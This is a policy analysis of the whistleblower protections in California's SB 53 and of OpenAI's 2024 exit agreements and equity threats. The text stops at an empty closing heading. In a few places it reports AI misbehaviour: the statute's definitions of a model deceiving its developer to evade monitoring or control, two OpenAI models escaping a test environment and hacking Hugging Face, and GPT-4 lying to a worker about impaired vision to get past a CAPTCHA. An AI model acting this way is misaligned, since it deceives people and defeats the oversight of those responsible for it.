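# The Evidence Behind Whistleblower Protections for AI Lab Employees in California's SB 53

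## What does SB 53 protect, and what did earlier law leave out?

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law covering the companies that train the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires those companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents to the state. It also adds a chapter to California's Labor Code that bars them from silencing or punishing certain employees who report such risk.

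SB 53's disclosure duties and whistleblower protections both address an information gap, since people inside a company know facts bearing on serious risk that public officials do not. The disclosure duties require the company to report those facts, and the whistleblower protections cover employees who might report them if the company doesn't. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the overall design as trusting companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

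Supporters of SB 53's whistleblower protections usually cite events of 2024 at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT: the agreements that departing staff signed, an open letter from AI company employees asking for a "right to warn", and a series of resignations from safety teams. How much these events prove depends partly on what California law already covered, which was a good deal.

### The bill's course

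In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener carried SB 1047, a much more demanding bill that would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk, required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how anyone used them, and asked a working group of experts for a report. Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to the legislative record in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves an early text that had only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May. The working group reported in June, and in July, six months after the bill was introduced, Wiener added the disclosure duties, drawing on the group's recommendations, as Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener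 Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced. Later amendments, the last on 5 September, narrowed the bill, including the group of people it protects. The Assembly passed it 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day.

### What companies must disclose

The definitions below come from the signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), because summaries of it differ on important points. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

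| Duty | Who owes it | What it involves | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | A document on how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Basic facts about each new model by the time of release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and the results | The public |
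| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets | The Office of Emergency Services (OES), in confidence |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | A report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | OES, outside the public records law |
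| Urgent disclosure | All frontier developers | Disclosure within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

Summaries often get the last row wrong. Under the statute, the 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, but *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, says it goes to OES. The analysis is otherwise the most careful guide to the whistleblower chapter.

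The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The legislature set no standard for any of them. A company must describe how it "approaches" each one, and an honest description of a minimal approach could satisfy the text. But the company must also "comply with" what it writes. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, and much of the whistleblower protection depends on that duty.

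Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

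A breach carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

### The two definitions that set the scope

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

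- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

As LawAI notes, the second item does not cover the risk of a cyberattack in which a person directs the model, however large the damage. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

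Four events count as a "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can occur before any harm is done. The definition is also hard to meet in practice. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reported that this triggered no disclosure rule.

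The Labor Code chapter repeats both definitions with small changes that widen them. It refers to foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of any size, instead of the frontier models named in the disclosure half of the law. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of its smaller models, even though the company has no duty to report incidents involving that model. The Labor Code version of the first incident also includes property damage. Both differences remain in FindLaw's copy of the code, current to 1 January 2026.

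### What section 1102.5 already did

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee in any industry. SB 53 did not change it; its last amendment took effect in January 2024, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*. Under the text on FindLaw, an employer may not adopt or enforce a rule, regulation or policy that stops an employee from giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employer also may not retaliate against an employee who gives such information. An employer that violates the section owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other remedies.

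All of this applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the report reveals a breach of some statute, rule or regulation. Courts have interpreted this requirement fairly generously. In *Contreras v. Green Thumb*, summarised in JD Supra's *Wage Complaints in California*, the Court of Appeal held that an employee who had misread a statute could still be protected, because he needed only a reasonable suspicion with some legal foundation, not proof of a violation. But the employee must still think the employer has broken some law.

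In an established industry this is usually easy to satisfy, because a serious hazard probably breaches some safety rule. The bill's sponsors, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), argued that AI, by contrast, had almost no rules, so dangerous conduct might well be legal and reporting it unprotected. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes the governor's working group's example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may clearly pose a risk yet violate no existing law.

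The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that existing law already covered AI safety. Besides the general whistleblower statute, they cited two laws that give their argument little support. Section 6310 of the Labor Code, by their own description, protects reports of unsafe working conditions or practices, but most of the people a released model might harm don't work at the company. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of fraud and securities violations. An employee could use it to report that the company had misled shareholders about a danger, but not to report the danger itself. The groups' stronger objection was that illegality gives employer and employee a fairly clear standard, whereas people who work on AI disagree in good faith about what is dangerous.

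Section 1102.5 also had two narrower weaknesses. It forbids rules, regulations and policies that stop employees from reporting, but does not mention contracts, so an employer could at least argue that it does not cover an individual non-disclosure agreement. It also does not apply to employers' rules protecting trade secret information, or to action against employees who violate the confidentiality of that information. An AI company could easily claim the details of an unreleased model as a trade secret.

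### What sections 1107 to 1107.2 add

The new chapter protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition does not list job titles, and its reach is uncertain. A broad reading includes information security staff, while a narrow one might cover only part of a safety team.

A covered employee may report a developer if they have reasonable cause to believe either that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53's disclosure provisions. Reasonable cause is a familiar legal standard. The chapter's main addition to California law is that employees may report such a danger even if the developer has broken no law.

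The statute lists four recipients for such a report: federal authorities, the Attorney General, anyone who has authority over the employee, and any covered colleague with the power to look into the problem or fix it. The list does not include journalists, the public or OES, which receives companies' own incident reports. The employee may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, whose staff must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

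The chapter goes further than section 1102.5 on contracts. A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a rule or policy, or sign or enforce a contract, that prevents a protected report. The March 2025 draft in AGORA did not mention contracts in this clause. A separate clause forbids contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5. Neither clause bans non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements in general, so a company can still ask for silence towards the press, competitors and anyone else outside the listed channels. The new chapter has no trade-secret exception of its own.

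Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The person reporting gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except for any officer or director accused in the report. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use this process, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone who reports internally in good faith but without reasonable cause has used the process properly, yet has no claim under the new chapter if the company works out who they are and retaliates.

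An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report was more likely than not (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard) a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. While the case is pending, a court can order the company to stop the retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to issue the order, and an appeal does not suspend it. An employee who wins may recover attorney's fees.

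SB 53's $1 million penalty does not apply to retaliation. According to LawAI, the maximum state penalty for retaliation is $10,000, under section 1102.5, so an employee's own lawsuit is the larger threat to a company of this size.

### One release, before and after

Suppose a large AI developer has published a policy of not releasing a model until it has tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. An employee learns that managers released a model before the test was finished. She writes to the Attorney General about it, and the company fires her.

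In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, her position was weak. No California statute required the company to have the policy or to follow it. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of law, and her letter reported that the company had broken a promise. She might have argued that the published policy misled consumers, and the leniency of *Contreras* would have helped her there, but that argument would have been about consumer law rather than the weapon that concerned her. The company could also have accused her of revealing trade secrets.

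In 2026 the same release is probably illegal. If the testing rule is part of the company's frontier AI framework, the company has violated state law by failing to follow that framework. Any employee, whether she evaluates models or works in payroll, can now report the violation under section 1102.5, and the new chapter expressly preserves that right for people who are not covered employees. Covered employees are also protected against silencing contracts.

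The outcome could change if the managers first rewrote the framework to drop the test and then released the model. The company must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the law's text doesn't require it to wait before releasing the model. The release may then be lawful, in which case the payroll employee has nothing to report under section 1102.5. A covered employee can still go to the Attorney General if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. That is hard to show when the test that would have assessed the danger is unfinished.

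A company that earns less than $500 million a year has no duty to keep a framework, so SB 53 does not make it illegal for the company to break its own safety policy unless it also makes a false statement about how it manages the risk.

An employee would ideally speak up before the release, but the new chapter protects a report that the developer "has violated" the disclosure half. If the framework required the test by a certain date, the violation may already be complete. If it required the test only before release, she is reporting a violation that has not happened yet, and a court could rule either way on whether that report is protected. A covered employee could instead rely on the catastrophic-risk ground, which has no such limit because it concerns activities that "pose" a danger, but that ground is not available to her colleague in payroll.

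## What evidence did California lawmakers cite?

California's lawmakers made little use of the OpenAI events that supporters of SB 53's whistleblower protections usually cite. The committee analyses of April, July and September 2025, the sponsors' letters they quote, and the testimony at the Assembly privacy committee's two hearings never mention OpenAI's exit agreements, the "right to warn" letter or any resignation. Lawmakers relied on general reasoning about why insiders matter and on the expert judgement of the governor's working group. They also cited documented events concerning the abilities of AI models or the conduct of other industries.

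A search did not find the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53, which leaves an important gap in this record. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection left the merits of the whistleblower provisions to the judiciary committee, which had passed the bill 12–0 and, in the privacy committee's words, "thoroughly analyzed" that part of it. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2025) lists SB 53 for 1 July. The committee may have discussed it on 15 July instead, because Wiener told the privacy committee on the morning of 16 July that he had talked about audits "last night in Judiciary Committee", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). If any California document discusses the OpenAI events in detail, it is probably the judiciary committee's analysis, so the legislature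 may have considered them.

### General reasoning about insiders

In April, before the bill had any disclosure duties, the state Senate Judiciary Committee gave the whistleblower protections more attention than the privacy committee did later. Its staff described an "information asymmetry" in which foundation models are so complex that companies know far more about them than regulators or the public do, and most government bodies can't evaluate them without help from insiders. The staff also cited a "regulatory vacuum", arguing that with so few rules in place, employees who raise concerns may be one of the few checks on a company before harm occurs.

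Both arguments are plausible, but the staff offered no evidence for either. The only footnote in their analysis cites a Washington Post article about universities' lack of computing power, which supports the case for the computing cluster. They did not identify any employee who had kept quiet, or any fact that an employee knew and officials needed.

Still, the point about expertise is a better argument for whistleblower protections than it first appears. A disclosure duty can give officials facts they lack, but if they also can't tell which facts matter, an employee who can point to the worrying test result is useful even when the company has already disclosed it somewhere in a long document. The staff did not develop this argument, but it is a reason to want both the disclosure duty and the whistleblower protections.

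The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for the final vote in September, contains less of the argument than the April text. It repeats two of the April paragraphs nearly word for word, including a description of whistleblowers as often the "last line of defense" against corporate incentives. But it omits the paragraphs on information asymmetry and the regulatory vacuum, and it says whistleblower protections "can be crucial", while the April text called them "crucial".

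The bill's findings, the opening statements in which the legislature explains why it is acting, do mention information asymmetry. The July draft said that an asymmetry "can develop" when companies research the effects of their own technologies, and that whistleblower protections and public information sharing are "key instruments" for increasing transparency. These statements are about industry in general. A court interpreting the whistleblower chapter could learn from them that the legislature wanted more transparency, but not whether anything had been keeping employees quiet or what it was.

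Lawmakers made similar arguments at the hearings. In July Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, agreed with the sponsors that existing law protected too little, because the state needed to hear about risks before anyone had broken the law. At the 11 September hearing, which CalMatters transcribed under the same title, the vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked whether people with bad intentions would obey the law at all. Bauer-Kahan replied that such people would not identify themselves, and that the protections would let well-meaning people inside the companies come forward. Wiener said that someone at a lab who sees a danger to the public should be able to speak without fear of retribution.

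None of the supporting witnesses at these two hearings spoke from experience of doing safety work at an AI lab. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who co-founded the company behind Google Docs, said in July that the bill's reporting requirements and whistleblower protections would provide missing information. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, spoke in September about holding AI companies to their voluntary promises. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, spoke at both hearings about the computing cluster.

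### The working group's judgement

The most important expert opinion in the record came from the governor's working group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The privacy committee quoted the relevant passage, from page 29 of the group's June 2025 report, in July and September.

The passage builds on an earlier survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions, including US federal law and the European Union. These laws tend to protect people who report on an appropriate topic and follow the established procedure. Many focus on violations of law, which is why the group used the example of the company that ignores its own safety policy. The group concluded that policymakers "may consider" covering a broader range of activities and suggested borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from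 fields such as cybersecurity.

This is the best-supported argument in the record for protecting reports of dangers that break no law, and anyone can check it by reading the statutes. But it shows only that a worried employee might have lacked protection. To show that this produced an information gap, the group needed evidence that employees withheld serious information because of the law, and the quoted passage gives none.

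The sponsors presented the group's advice as firmer than it was. In a letter on the expanded bill, the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that the report "recommends strengthening whistleblower protections", then quoted the sentence in which the group says only that policymakers "may consider" it. They also acknowledged that the report endorsed no specific legislation. Their letter appears in the July committee analysis, the Senate floor analysis and the Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September text. Counting the committee's own quotations, lawmakers could read the same few sentences from page 29 in four documents, and twice in one of them. A reader might easily have mistaken one piece of support for several.

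The Assembly floor analysis also described an outdated version of the whistleblower provisions. The spring version covered "critical risk" and false statements about managing it, but the July bill already used "catastrophic risk" and protected reports of any violation of the disclosure rules.

The working group also argued that developers alone cannot fully understand so new a technology, which limits what their disclosures can reveal. Newman made a similar point in July when he said he had never seen a technology so poorly understood by its own builders. The group concluded that outside experts should evaluate models. The privacy committee added yearly independent audits to the bill, starting in 2030, but later amendments removed them. Employees' disclosures are limited in the same way, since employees can't report a danger that nobody in the company has found.

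### Documented events

The July analysis cites many documented events, most of them about what AI models can do. Students in a classroom exercise at MIT used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons agents. During a test, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a human worker that it had impaired vision so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The committee also quoted OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 and o4-mini models, which said the models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

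These examples make it reasonable to worry about serious risk, but they are much weaker evidence that companies were hiding it, because OpenAI published the GPT-4 and o3 findings itself before any California law required it to. The committee's staff partly answered this objection by noting that such reports vary widely in detail between developers. Outsiders also can't tell from a published report what the company left out.

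The staff cited companies in two older industries that the working group had studied, tobacco and energy, as examples of companies that kept knowledge of dangers to themselves. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and energy companies documented harms that might prove irreversible in their internal research. These cases are evidence that an information gap can last for a long time when the facts threaten a company's business. But the staff used the tobacco case to argue for transparency reports and the energy case to argue for audits, and did not connect either to whistleblowers.

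The record comes closest to the OpenAI events in a spring letter from the three sponsors and their allies, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted. They wrote that companies "in general" offer or require broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which often forbid nearly every disclosure that the law does not expressly protect. In practice, they said, these agreements can stop an employee from reporting a good-faith safety concern to the government.

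That is a factual claim, and OpenAI's exit agreements were the obvious example, but the sponsors named no company and quoted no contract. A senator reading the letter couldn't have known whether the sponsors had seen one such agreement or many. A general practice is a better reason for a statute than one company's agreements, which might instead justify a lawsuit against that company.

The bill also did not yet address the problem the sponsors described. By July, the legislature had added contracts to its main clause. The sponsors' complaint may have led to the change, though this is not stated in the committee analyses. In the part of their letter on the expanded bill that the privacy committee quoted, the sponsors no longer mentioned agreements and based their case for whistleblower protections on the working group.

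Nobody gave lawmakers any numbers. According to the Senate floor analysis, the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected that enforcing the whistleblower provisions would cost the Labor Commissioner an "unknown but potentially significant amount", depending on how many violations occurred. The law should eventually produce some figures, because the Attorney General must send the legislature an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports every year from January 2027, according to the privacy committee's September analysis.

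### Who did name the OpenAI insiders?

On 17 September 2024, in the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held *Oversight of AI* (2024), a hearing subtitled "Insiders' Perspectives". The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy; and William Saunders. Saunders told the senators in his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), that he had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years.

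Harris's organisation, which later supported SB 53, had a representative in the room when a former OpenAI employee testified. Wiener and the sponsors very likely knew what OpenAI's former staff had been saying, but they did not cite it as evidence in their published case for the bill.

The only link to the departures in the Assembly analyses is a footnote about when AI might match human abilities. In it, the staff cited *AI 2027*, a forecast led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, but they cited him only as a forecaster. The bill's registered supporters include his organisation, the AI Futures Project, and the Signals Network, a charity that helps whistleblowers. The Signals Network could presumably have described actual cases, but the analyses quote nothing from either group.

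Press coverage was sometimes just as indirect. In *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a CalMatters guide to the bill, Johnson wrote that AI researchers had called for whistleblower protections before. He probably meant the 2024 letter, though he did not name it. Senator Scott Wiener's own publicity concentrated on transparency. After the bill passed, his office quoted eight supporters in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, none of whom mentioned whistleblowers.

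### What opponents said

The whistleblower provisions faced almost no resistance at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no opposition in time for its April hearing and passed the bill 13–0. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce confirmed in July that the Chamber had taken no position on the earlier version. This may help explain why the evidence was so thin, since the sponsors did not have to persuade anyone who doubted the problem existed.

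The Chamber began to object after Wiener added the disclosure duties. In July, it and its allies wrote that the whistleblower chapter needed more protection against abuse, which could damage a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. They thought the chapter might protect anyone who worked on trust and safety or tested models. They also opposed counting contractors as employees. The legislature later removed contractors as part of a broader narrowing of the protections, which the San Francisco Public Press, in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, dates to between 2 and 5 September. The Chamber of Progress, another technology association, complained that the definition of catastrophic risk invited "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators" and could penalise responsible developers.

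Even after the narrowing, the Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that a special standard for a single industry would set a poor precedent and cause confusion elsewhere. They also claimed that existing law already covered AI safety.

None of these groups gave an example of an employee who had misused whistleblower protections to leak a trade secret, so their fear of abuse was as undocumented as the sponsors' claim about contracts. They also didn't deny that insiders know things that officials don't. Daylami came close to saying so when she argued against independent audits at the July hearing, where she said that "no one understands this technology better than our own developers". If that is true, the state has good reason to want to hear from those developers.

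OpenAI is almost absent from the record, so lawmakers heard no defence or explanation of its agreements from the company itself. Johnson says OpenAI opposed the bill because it wanted the federal government to set a national policy, but the committee's lists of registered opponents do not include it. When Dixon asked in September why the large platforms had taken no position, Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. Anthropic, however, had written in support.

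### The labs' existing channels

In their spring letter, the sponsors also wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes for raising concerns, so requiring one would merely "codify what is an emerging industry norm". They meant this as reassurance that the bill would place little burden on companies. But a sceptic could have asked why the state needed to require something that the main companies were already doing.

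The sponsors wrote in their letter that they wanted an anonymous channel because employees in a fiercely competitive industry may fear dismissal if they take a concern to their supervisors. Employees also need somewhere else to go if the company doesn't fix the problem. This reasoning is sensible, but the sponsors cited no case in which an existing channel had failed. They also did not say whether those channels allowed anonymous reports, or whether directors ever saw the reports.

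They also did not say when the companies had set up the channels. The date matters for OpenAI. If its channel existed before the 2024 departures, that would raise the question of why it was not enough for the people who left. Creating the channel afterwards would suggest that public criticism had already fixed part of the problem, at least for as long as OpenAI chose to keep the channel open.

Anthropic's letter of support, quoted in the September analysis, gave a reason to worry about that last condition. Anthropic wrote that without the bill, labs with increasingly powerful models might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic had an interest in binding its competitors to rules it said it already followed, but the same pressure could plausibly lead a company to weaken a voluntary reporting channel. The spring letter gave lawmakers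 no way to judge how likely that was.

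## What did OpenAI's exit agreements forbid?

OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose equity they had already earned. SB 53's sponsors told senators that AI companies' contracts could stop employees from reporting safety concerns. They named no company, but OpenAI's agreements are the best-documented example of what they described.

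The documents prove that OpenAI had the power to silence former staff. They are much weaker evidence that the agreements kept officials from learning about dangers. A ban on criticism differs from a ban on telling officials about a danger, and the reporting on these agreements doesn't identify any danger that went unreported because of them.

Most of what the public knows comes from two articles by the journalist Kelsey Piper. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement on 17 May, days after the two leaders of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people, had resigned. On 22 May Vox published her second article with key documents, including several versions of the exit papers. The second article is better evidence because readers can check the wording. OpenAI responded by apologising and changing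 the terms, which suggests the documents are genuine.

### What a departing employee promised

The exit agreement contained non-disparagement and non-disclosure clauses, and the ban on criticism had no end date. According to Piper, former employees would violate the agreement just by acknowledging that it existed.

That secrecy also meant that outsiders could not tell whether a former safety researcher who said nothing about OpenAI was satisfied or had signed away the right to complain. An official could have asked several former employees whether they were worried and learned nothing from their silence, without knowing why.

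Employees had already accepted confidentiality obligations when they joined OpenAI, and these continued after they left, whether or not they signed the exit agreement. A person who refused to sign therefore kept the right to criticize OpenAI, but not necessarily the right to reveal the confidential facts behind the criticism.

### How the equity created pressure to sign

OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay as equity units in a holding company. The units vested on a schedule set out in each employee's contract. Startup employees tend to assume that their employer can't take back vested equity, just as it can't take back salary it has already paid.

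Employees who resigned from OpenAI risked losing that equity. The separation letter that Vox published told employees with vested units that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, and an employer usually offers extra severance pay in return. OpenAI's exit papers added the lifelong ban on criticism. A contract normally needs "consideration", meaning something of value that each side gives the other, but OpenAI offered only equity the employee had already earned.

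In practice, people could have much less than 60 days. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to read them, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". A second employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is little time to find a lawyer and make a decision involving possibly millions of dollars, and most former employees signed.

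One man refused to sign the first version and took legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers, in which it no longer threatened that he might lose his units but said he would be excluded from future tender offers if he didn't sign. Tender offers are occasional sales that a private company arranges so that its shareholders can turn their shares into cash. OpenAI's units do not trade on a stock exchange, so an owner excluded from every tender offer might be unable to turn valuable units into cash. OpenAI could carry out this threat and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

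Former staff still depend on the company in this way. In July 2026, Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing" about his locked-up vested equity, which he called a "huge proportion of my net worth". He did not say that OpenAI had threatened him, but even without a threat he knew that his wealth depended on the company's decisions.

The holding company's incorporation documents gave OpenAI the authority to carry out both threats. Under these documents, a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days lost their vested units, and the company could choose who could sell in a tender offer. The company could also reduce to zero the vested units of any employee it dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company".

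The dismissal clause has received less attention than the exit agreement, but it may matter more for whistleblowing. It affected people who still worked at OpenAI and had current knowledge of its models, whereas the exit agreement affected those who had decided to leave. An employee fired for reporting a danger could also have lost years of past pay. It is unclear whether current employees knew about the clause, and it could have deterred only those who did.

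### Kokotajlo's decision

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. In a discussion that the user simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that the units were hard to value but that he thought they came to "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He confirmed to another user that this meant giving up $85 for every $15 his family kept.

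On those figures, the equity was worth nearly six times everything else the family owned, which shows why most people signed. He gave no dollar amount in the discussion, but if the units were worth $1 million, the family's other assets would have come to about $176,000.

In return, he kept the ability to criticise OpenAI. He added that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say, and that he was still "under confidentiality obligations" from when he joined.

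He probably kept the equity. OpenAI stated on 22 May that it had not taken away vested equity and never would, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", and he had not signed them. But he could not have known this when he refused, so his decision is good evidence that the threat looked real to someone facing it.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI first responded soon after the May article appeared, saying that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. She asked a spokesperson whether it was, who replied, "This statement reflects reality."

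On 18 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated that the company had never clawed back vested equity, but he admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it, and apologised. He wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have known. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

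Nothing in the published documents contradicts the claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity. But the threat could have worked even if the claim is true, because if nearly everyone signed and kept quiet, the company would have had almost nobody to punish.

Altman's claim not to have known is harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman's signature appears three times on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into those documents without his knowledge and did not get a direct answer.

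Altman may have signed without reading the clauses, since chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers give them. But Todor Markov, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to its competitor Anthropic, declared in an April 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the practice and how involved he was, as Fortune (2025) reported. The filing supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and it is one man's account. What Altman knew matters less to lawmakers than to his reputation. Either OpenAI's leadership chose to threaten its staff, or the company ran the system for about five years without its chief executive noticing, and in both cases lawmakers would have little reason to rely on a promise from management to behave better.

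On 22 May OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from them, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also bars the company from criticising the employee, and is more likely to come from a negotiated departure, perhaps by a senior person. OpenAI did not say how many mutual clauses it had. It said only two things about tender offers: former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and it didn't expect this to change.

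### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. The Washington Post (2024) reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who took concerns to federal regulators. Their lawyer, Stephen M. Kohn, wrote in a statement (Kohn, 2024) that he was acting for "one or more" employees or former employees, so there may have been only one whistleblower.

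The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. A follow-up letter of 1 July, which Warren and Trahan (2024) quote, listed four faults in OpenAI's agreements:

- the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
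- employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret;
- employees had to give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The consent requirement is the most important of these for SB 53 because it concerns disclosing facts to the government rather than criticizing the company. If the allegation is right, an employee who wanted to show a federal agency a confidential test result first needed consent from the company whose conduct she was reporting. But the letter is the complainants' own description of the contracts, which they gave to the SEC in confidence.

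OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, the Press Herald (2024) reported. That policy could have existed alongside the contracts, and an employee who read both might not have known which one OpenAI would follow.

A search found no public outcome of the complaint up to late 2026. That is little evidence about its merits, since the SEC would not even confirm to Business Insider that it had received a submission, according to *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). The SEC has continued to enforce the rule against others. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that it fined the retailer Foot Locker that month over separation agreements that made former staff give up whistleblower rewards, even though the agreements let them take part in SEC investigations.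 The SEC can evidently act on the wording of a contract alone, so even a ruling against OpenAI would not have shown that anyone had kept a danger secret.

The rule is also, like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, too narrow to help an employee whose concern was the danger itself rather than a breach of securities law.

### What senators asked, and what OpenAI answered

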